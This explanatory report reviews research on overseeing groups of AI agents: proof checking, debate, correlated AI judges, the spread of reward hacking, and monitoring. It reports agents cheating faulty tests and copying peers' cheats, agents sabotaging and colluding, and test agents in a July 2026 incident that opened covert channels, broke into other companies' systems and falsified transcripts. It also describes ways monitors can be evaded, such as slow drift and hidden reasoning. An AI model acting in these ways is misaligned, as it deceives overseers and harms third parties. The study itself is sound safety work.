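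This is one of the fairer comparisons between a group and separate agents, but it doesn't test a single agent with the whole group's budget. Such an agent could search the maze in order and remember where it had been, without needing messages. It might do as well as the team, or it might lose track as its history grew. Jha and colleagues also used only very small models and trained each version once. Both the teams and the solo agents first learned from examples of good searches, and without those examples the teams had no significant advantage.

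Training with a shared reward can also work with larger models. Zarov and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization in which a chief executive agent hires specialists. With eight hires, the organization scored 39.0% on a set of advanced proof problems, compared with 23.8% for a single agent, and it did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. On another benchmark, organizations with two or four hires started more slowly because they had to hire and plan, but they overtook the single agent within half an hour and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test. However, Jha and colleagues point out that the study doesn't show that the organizations beat a single agent making repeated attempts on the same budget.

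This kind of training rewards agents for what the group achieves, but not necessarily for telling outsiders what they are doing. Zarov and colleagues observed what they call "organisational insularity". They suspect it arose because training never rewarded external reporting, though their experiments don't establish the cause.

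## Can a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger group?

A weak overseer can judge very advanced work if a program can check it, as with mathematical proofs. Programs can't check most work, so a person or another AI has to judge it, and that judge may know less than the agents or make the same mistakes. Debate between two AI systems can help, mainly when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge hasn't seen. AI judges do badly at some of the work that matters most for oversight. In August 2026, when 19 models judged which of two safety research proposals was better, the best model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

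### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper, and reading it at one line per second without sleep would take more than six months. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had full confidence in the proof a day after the release.

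They could do this because a formal proof can be checked without trusting its author. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and it makes no difference whether the author is a person, one agent or the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

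The communities certified four things:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker went through all 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, on a machine running 64 threads. Another checker took about 28 minutes.

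Proof checkers can have bugs, and an agent could exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. The remedy was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming the usual axioms of set theory are sound. It was the fastest checker in Sutherland's record.

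### What a passed check leaves open

The formal statement may not match the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. An obvious way to write the theorem in Lean is that no natural numbers solve $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3, which is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People would notice this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check.

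The Riemann hypothesis left little room for this kind of mistake. The statement is two lines long: if the zeta function is zero at $s$, and $s$ is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is ½. It also excludes $s = 1$, where the function has no finite value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib.

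Other statements are much harder to check. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The statement of a theorem classifying the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main one. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

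Software has the same problem. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and requires its output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. If the developer also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that sorts the list and emails a copy to a stranger still passes, because both requirements concern only the output, not what else the program does.

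A valid proof also doesn't show how the agents found it. They might have broken into a computer along the way or used somebody's unpublished idea. Compiling the proof carries some risk too, because AI-written Lean code could in theory delete files on the machine that compiles it. Xena's author therefore first tried to compile another large AI proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The attempt ran out of memory, and the code compiled only later, on a much larger machine that Anthropic provided. The final checks of the Riemann proof ran on an exported file that could not execute anything.

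A check doesn't provide understanding either. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge thought most of it was probably unnecessary. He seems to have been right. A version that appeared on November 25 is still long, at 76,000 lines, but is less than half a percent of the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed this version with computer checks.

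### Debate before a judge

Most work can't be written in Lean. Whether a company should buy another, or whether a research plan is promising, depends on evidence and judgment. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for a person to judge such questions even when the AI knows much more. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, taking turns, and a judge who lacks their knowledge decides who won. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the best strategy is to be honest. (In the discussions described earlier, the agents look for a joint answer instead.)

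Suppose, for example, that the judge wants the sum of about a million numbers, which is too many to add, and the two debaters claim different totals. The judge asks each for the sum of the first half and the sum of the second half. Each debater's two sums have to add up to the total that debater claimed, so the debaters must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to see who lied. This takes the judge about 40 additions instead of a million.

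Irving and colleagues generalized this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If both debaters play perfectly, which real debaters don't, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, a class that is probably much smaller and whose problems have solutions that are easy to check.

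"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters with opposing claims chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

#### Tests with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters had read but the judge couldn't see. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotes were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Language models acting as judges scored 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

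Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that the experimenters assign to it. Debate did better on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the tasks where the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, and gave mixed results on the others. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

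Two studies from 2025 are also fairly encouraging about debate. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often overseers would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points above them. A chess player with that advantage would be expected to take about 91% of the points. The overseers would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, which is not reliable but is well above the 9% to 14% in three other games, one of which involved finding a backdoor hidden in code.

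The large gains in Khan and colleagues' experiment also depended on an automatic check of quotes. The judge could not read the story but knew for certain which quotes came from it. A group's work would often provide similar evidence, such as log files, data or program output. The case for debate is weaker when the two sides have no such evidence and differ only in their reasoning.

### Arguments too long to refute

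In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with debate, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives an argument with a thousand steps. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false, but can't point to the mistake. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding it is 1%.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that the other side calls flawed. Some true conclusions need an argument with a thousand steps, and a dishonest opponent could call that argument flawed too, so the judge couldn't tell the two situations apart. The problem didn't arise in the example with the million numbers because the honest debater could work out every partial sum and so always knew which half was wrong.

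A stronger group can write longer arguments, but its opponent can also be a group. If someone can find the mistake by reading each step carefully, a thousand agents can read one step each. Dividing the work doesn't help if finding the mistake means solving a problem too hard for all of them, such as factoring an enormous number.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one of several proposed repairs, a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, however much the dishonest side uses. It requires the honest side to carry out the whole argument step by step, so it doesn't cover cases where that side knows the answer but has no such argument for it.

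The same three researchers extended this work in 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a smaller claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake, because a prover that doesn't know where it is either can't reliably pick a claim that the estimator has misjudged.

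An honest debater can provably win this game with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but only if the answer is "stable", meaning that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Long chains of reasoning often fail this condition. A conclusion that needs a thousand independent steps is about 90% likely if each step is 99.99% likely to be right, but only about 37% likely if each is 99.9% likely, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. An argument that rests on several separate lines of evidence is more stable, because an error in one of them matters less.

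The most complete fix is to make every step checkable by a program, because obfuscation is a problem only for steps that need judgment. The Riemann proof is far longer than any argument in these experiments, but its length was no obstacle because a program could check all of it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

People can't read everything a large group of agents produces, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges. But a judge can make the same mistakes as the agents it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how much this matters.

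They first needed a good measure of similarity. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues correct for this by comparing the agreement they observe with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. For example, suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree 41% of the time, so if these two agree 70% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.49. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree 81% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is only 0.46. The second pair agrees more often but is slightly less similar. (The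 full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation arises because more accurate models are also more similar to good judges. After correcting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, which is still substantial. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged that the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 71% of the time and that Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

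A simple explanation may account for much of this: a judge without an answer key tends to accept any answer that matches its own. If the judge is wrong on 30 out of 100 questions and another model gives the same wrong answer on 20 of them, that model gets 20 undeserved points, while a model that shares only five of the judge's mistakes gets five. Goel and colleagues compare the effect to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but this explanation involves no preference, so telling the judge to be impartial wouldn't help. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough either, since the correlation held across model families.

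#### Small teachers and larger students

Similarity matters for training too. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels produced by models of 1 to 3 billion. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and it is hopeful for anyone who has to supervise a system more capable than themselves.

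Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy). This makes sense, because a supervisor has little to teach a student that already makes the same mistakes. For comparison, copies of the students were trained on the true answers. On questions that these copies got wrong but the supervisor got right, the students were right 42% of the time, so they must have gained some knowledge that only the supervisor had.

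The supervisors were weak only in size. They had already trained on the task and were about 4 points more accurate than the students at the start. An overseer of a strong group would often be less accurate than the group, and this experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

#### Are models becoming more alike?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, AI judges will become less useful while people come to depend on them more.

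Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern later in 2025. One of their two leaderboards was also run by Hugging Face, so the studies are not fully independent, but the pattern appeared on the other leaderboard too. Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the pattern. Studies from 2026, such as Kohli's with nine judges, show that models still make many of the same mistakes, but these studies don't track the trend over time. The trend therefore looks fairly solid up to early 2025, but it is less certain whether it has continued since.

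### Choosing between safety proposals

AI safety research is a natural task to delegate to groups of agents, but someone then has to decide which of their ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can make this decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. Four researchers from a pool of ten safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

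The test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The model has to pick the one this researcher preferred. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first, agreed with the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were close to chance.

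Even the 60% could be mostly luck. If 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers', the best of them would still score about 60% on average on a test of 92 independent pairs. Here some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent and luck plays a larger role. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, and by a similar amount in a second version of the test, which suggests some real ability, though not much. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near it.

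Some of the models' errors had obvious causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. That is a difference of only about three pairs, but the change is easy to try.

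The human figure also needs care, because the researchers looked for cases on which people agree. Anthropic explains that they did this because human judgment is the only standard available. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all the judgments was 49%. Discussion raised agreement only among the judgments that researchers were strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%, and requiring a two-point difference raised it further. People are therefore better than models on the pairs where people are confident, and there may be no reliable judge of the rest.

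A score of 100% is not a realistic target either, because the labels are researchers' judgments, which are sometimes wrong. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposals would have succeeded. If one proposal in each pair is better, and two equally good researchers agree 77% of the time while making independent mistakes, each of them is right about 87% of the time. A model that was always right would then score only about 87%.

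Models do much better when they can measure the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, while another agent ran the experiments and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the experimental computation, though the 95% interval for its advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that automated researchers could reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in models, including deception and flattery, when public benchmarks measured it.

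Both *TASTE* and *TasteVal* test research taste, but in *TasteVal* a bad idea produces a bad score, and the model can try something else. This suggests that groups of agents will speed up the measurable parts of safety research first. An overseer may then have to judge many more proposals that are hard to measure, with little help from AI judges. A benchmark is also a weaker check than a proof checker, because an agent can raise its score without fixing the problem the benchmark is supposed to measure.

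### What a panel of dissimilar judges can add

Using several AI judges may not be much better than using one, because models do not judge independently. Thirteen independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach 77% by majority vote, matching the researchers' accuracy on *TASTE*. But Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent voters, and two voters at 60% do no better than one. Only one model on *TASTE* reached 60%, so a panel would also have to include members whose accuracy was close to chance.

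A panel of judges is more useful for flagging reports for human review than for deciding by majority vote. Suppose the overseer sends a report to a person whenever any judge objects, and the first judge misses 20% of seriously flawed reports. If a second judge also misses 20%, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 4% of flawed reports get past both. If the second judge is similar to the first and misses 80% of the flawed reports that the first one missed, 16% get past both. A dissimilar judge therefore helps much more than a similar one, and could be worth adding even if it is less accurate overall.

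Sending a report to a person whenever either of two dissimilar judges objects causes more false alarms than using one judge. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of good reports, up to 20% of good reports go to a person. That may be acceptable for a few important decisions but not for millions of messages.

An overseer can use Goel and colleagues' method to measure how similar the judges are, with a few hundred examples of known quality. The comparison should also include the agents that wrote the work, since a panel whose members all differ from one another may still contain one that makes the same mistakes as those agents. Changing what a judge can see or do may help more than changing the model. One judge could run the code, another could compare the report with the original data, and a third could argue against the conclusion to the person making the decision.

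## Does watching each agent show what the group is doing?

Checking a group's finished work doesn't reveal everything the agents did to produce it, so an overseer also has to watch their conduct. Watching agents one at a time can mislead, because an agent that follows the rules when working alone may break them after seeing another agent do so. In experiments from November 2026, one example of successful cheating raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one model and from 9% to 86% for another. Much less evidence exists on how to watch a group as a whole, and most of it comes from simulations and from a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

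### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether it spreads between agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions before each one, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. An agent therefore cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

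About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of them cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's cheat doesn't explain all of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid then gave the sentence to agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty file and instructions without the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. So the wording of the instructions was enough to produce the first cheats.

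A cleaner comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the file. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| One | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| Three | 100 | 94 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. This may not hold for Claude models in general. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

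#### What rejecting the cheat changed

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too.

Vaid suggests that agents copy the cheat because the "accepted" label acts as permission and because the cheat itself shows them a method that works. Seeing the method seems to matter a lot, since 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when the labels were removed, compared with 81 with labels. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. Much of this "social" effect may therefore not require a teammate.

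Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the file had no labels, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the cheat carried an "accepted" label, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning.

The effect mostly lasted only as long as the conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Restarting agents might therefore be an easy way to limit the spread, although it discards useful context.

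#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, agents cheated 44% of the time if at least one neighbor had cheated, and 2% otherwise.

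The planted cheater probably didn't start most of this cheating. Its six neighbors were at most 3% of the ordinary agents, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round had probably never seen its code. Watching honest agents fail may have been enough to prompt it. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty file. None of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated, so the gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect which problem the agents had.

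All the experiments used programming problems that agents could pass only by cheating. In ordinary work, agents would also see honest solutions succeed, which might make cheating less attractive. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study provides little evidence of how often one would appear in practice.

### Why sabotage can fail where cheating spreads

In the survival-ranking tests described earlier, discussion reduced the effect of a saboteur's bad advice. This is consistent with Vaid because the set-ups differed. The ranking teams had to agree on one answer, so the saboteur had one vote among several, and its ranking looked bad to everyone else. In Vaid's teams, each agent submitted its own program, so nobody could outvote a cheat, and copying the cheat helped an agent achieve its goal of passing the test.

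A cheat that works needs only one supporter at first, like a right answer that one member can demonstrate to the others. Discussion may therefore protect a group from advice that looks wrong but not from a forbidden shortcut that visibly succeeds. Neither study tested a saboteur who offers such a shortcut to a team that must give a joint answer.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts group failures into three classes. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals work against each other. In collusion, agents cooperate although people need them not to, as when competing sellers fix prices. One of the paper's case studies is pricing software at German gas stations. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including unequal information and competitive pressure.

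Anthropic saw examples of all three in experiments with its Claude models:

- **Miscoordination:** Agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.
- **Conflict:** Three copies of a model each had orders to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.
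- **Collusion:** Agents that sold the same product agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices exactly by reading the public listings.

Reading the agents' messages wouldn't reveal the last kind of collusion, because the agents sent none. Equal prices wouldn't prove it, since sellers with the same costs may match prices while competing. An overseer would have to check whether prices stayed well above cost, which is a fact about the whole market.

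Reducing one kind of failure can also make another worse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) cites a Claude model that Anthropic had trained partly to resist exploitation by other agents. In a simulated business competition, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. But agents that cooperate readily may go along with a group that is breaking the rules.

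### Making the shared environment safe

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that developers should put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into the agents themselves. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time.

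They argue that well-behaved agents don't necessarily add up to a well-behaved group, and that no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents. People have laws, reputations and social norms that help them lose less by showing restraint, but AI agents have little of this so far.

In Vaid's results, cheating depended on both the environment and the model. The same model with the same rules cheated far more often when the shared file contained an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest even with one in view. Small changes to an environment can also help some models much more than others. Admitting in a note that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

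Someone also has to run the environment. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer an arrangement like that of markets, where different institutions hold different powers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose team-training experiment appears above. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than in its products. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but some that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. They began to divide up work, got onto the internet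 and entered other companies' systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

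Agents influenced one another both toward taking part and against it. One agent hesitated because it had no authorization to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI attributes the improvised communication partly to training. It trains models to work together using an official tool, and believes this taught them to look for other channels when the tool was missing. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted misbehaving agents as well as making agents behave worse, and this incident alone isn't enough to tell how large each effect was.

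### A record of the whole group

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) explains that separate checks on each agent can miss what the agents do together. One remedy is to record every agent's messages and actions in a single chronological log. Agents shouldn't be able to read or edit this log, since cheating can spread when they see one another's work.

Watching each agent would have revealed a lot in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the ones it had in July might have done worse. Such monitors also depend on agents writing openly about their plans. Anderson warns that if training penalizes whatever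 a monitor catches, models may learn to hide it.

Records can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

The main difficulty is the time it takes to read every message. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages would take a person nearly five weeks of full-time work, and the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run would take almost four years. In practice, AI models have to do most of the reading. OpenAI says it is using significantly more computation for monitoring, but gives no figure.

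#### An alarm for the group

An overseer can also look for changes in the group as a whole. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted a method that factories use to notice when a process goes wrong. The monitor regularly asks every agent the same questions and condenses the answers into one number, $S_t$, for the state of the group at time $t$. It raises an alarm when

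$$|S_t - \mu| > k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of earlier values, and $k$ sets the sensitivity.

Helm and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of five agents, which had to keep track of facts that changed over time. When they calculated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only once, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. When they kept recalculating them from the latest 200 steps, the false alarms mostly stopped, but a saboteur could avoid detection by changing slowly. The monitor caught an agent that went bad over 10 steps and mostly missed one that took 800.

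If the group's number rises by $0.01\sigma$ at each step, it stays only about $1\sigma$ above its average over the last 200 steps, well within a limit of $3\sigma$. But after 800 steps it has moved by $8\sigma$. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces a trade-off between flagging honest learning and missing slow sabotage.

The method also takes a lot of computation for large groups, since asking 10,000 agents 50 questions each means generating half a million answers per check. And with $k = 3$ and normally distributed values, a monitor that checks once a minute would raise about four false alarms a day.

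A more ambitious aim is to tell when a group has acquired a goal of its own. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a formal framework for deciding when several agents act as if they were one agent pursuing a single goal. The framework would also be relevant to debate before a judge, which fails if the two debaters secretly work together. So far it only defines the problem, and it would need further work before an overseer could use it to detect such groups. The agents in the Hugging Face incident called themselves a "swarm", but that doesn't settle whether they were one agent in this sense.

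### Tracing a result to its sources

If every message and piece of work carries a record of where it came from, an overseer who finds a mistake can look for everything that depends on it. Wijk and colleagues did some of this tracing after the Hugging Face incident. They found that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the share among all agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

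Tracing the incident took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, working with more than a thousand transcripts and a lot of help from AI models, and they still had to leave much of it out. Tracing would take less work if developers built it in from the start, but none of these studies measures the effort required or tests whether tracing prevents harm.

Tracing messages also misses influence that doesn't pass through them, such as when an agent copies a cheat from a shared file. To catch this, developers would have to record what each agent read as well as the messages it received. They could then correct an error at its source and tell every agent that had relied on it. The audit line in Vaid's experiment is a simple version of this, and 68% of agents still copied the cheat.

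### Central checkpoints

A checkpoint holds work or risky actions until a reviewer approves them. Kim and colleagues found some support for central checking, since groups with an orchestrator failed less often than groups that merged their work unchecked. Vaid's AI reviewer kept nearly every cheat from being accepted, but rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, where other agents could copy them. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and asks whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread, but tested neither idea.

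Checking actions before agents carry them out looks promising. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Like the tests of the monitors, these were run after the incident, and a reviewer that resembles the agents may miss the same problems they do.

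Agents also need a way to tell a real approval from a message sent by another agent, or they may again act on an unauthorized "go". OpenAI is now training models to distrust such instructions.

A step that all the agents' work must pass through can become a bottleneck. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the share of code changes that were merged into the shared version fell as the groups grew. Two groups of 80 agents, each running on a different older model, proposed 876 and 980 changes, and most were still waiting to be merged at the end. Groups running on some newer models merged most of their changes, but mainly because the agents avoided one another's files.

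### Limits on the number of agents

A developer can cap how many helpers an agent may start. OpenAI's official collaboration tool, for example, lets a model start only a few. That cap could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI itself had started tens of thousands of agents for the tests.

Group size alone doesn't seem to cause cheating. When the shared file was empty, Vaid found no cheaters among 155 agents in teams of 7 and two among 159 in teams of 256. The number of agents that see each piece of work may matter more. Suppose each cheat reaches $k$ agents that haven't seen one before, and each of them copies it with probability $c$. One cheat then leads to $kc$ more, and cheating grows if $kc$ is above 1. If $c$ were 34%, the share of agents that cheated after the AI reviewer's rejections, a cheat seen by six such agents would lead to about two more. A cheat seen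 by two would lead to about 0.7, so the cheating would die out.

This is a rough guide, since real agents often see the same cheats and some would have cheated anyway. Cutting links also slows the spread of good ideas. In the experiment on unfamiliar games, that spread let three communicating agents match 13 separate ones. No direct evidence yet shows that limiting the number of agents, or the links between them, makes a deployed group safer.

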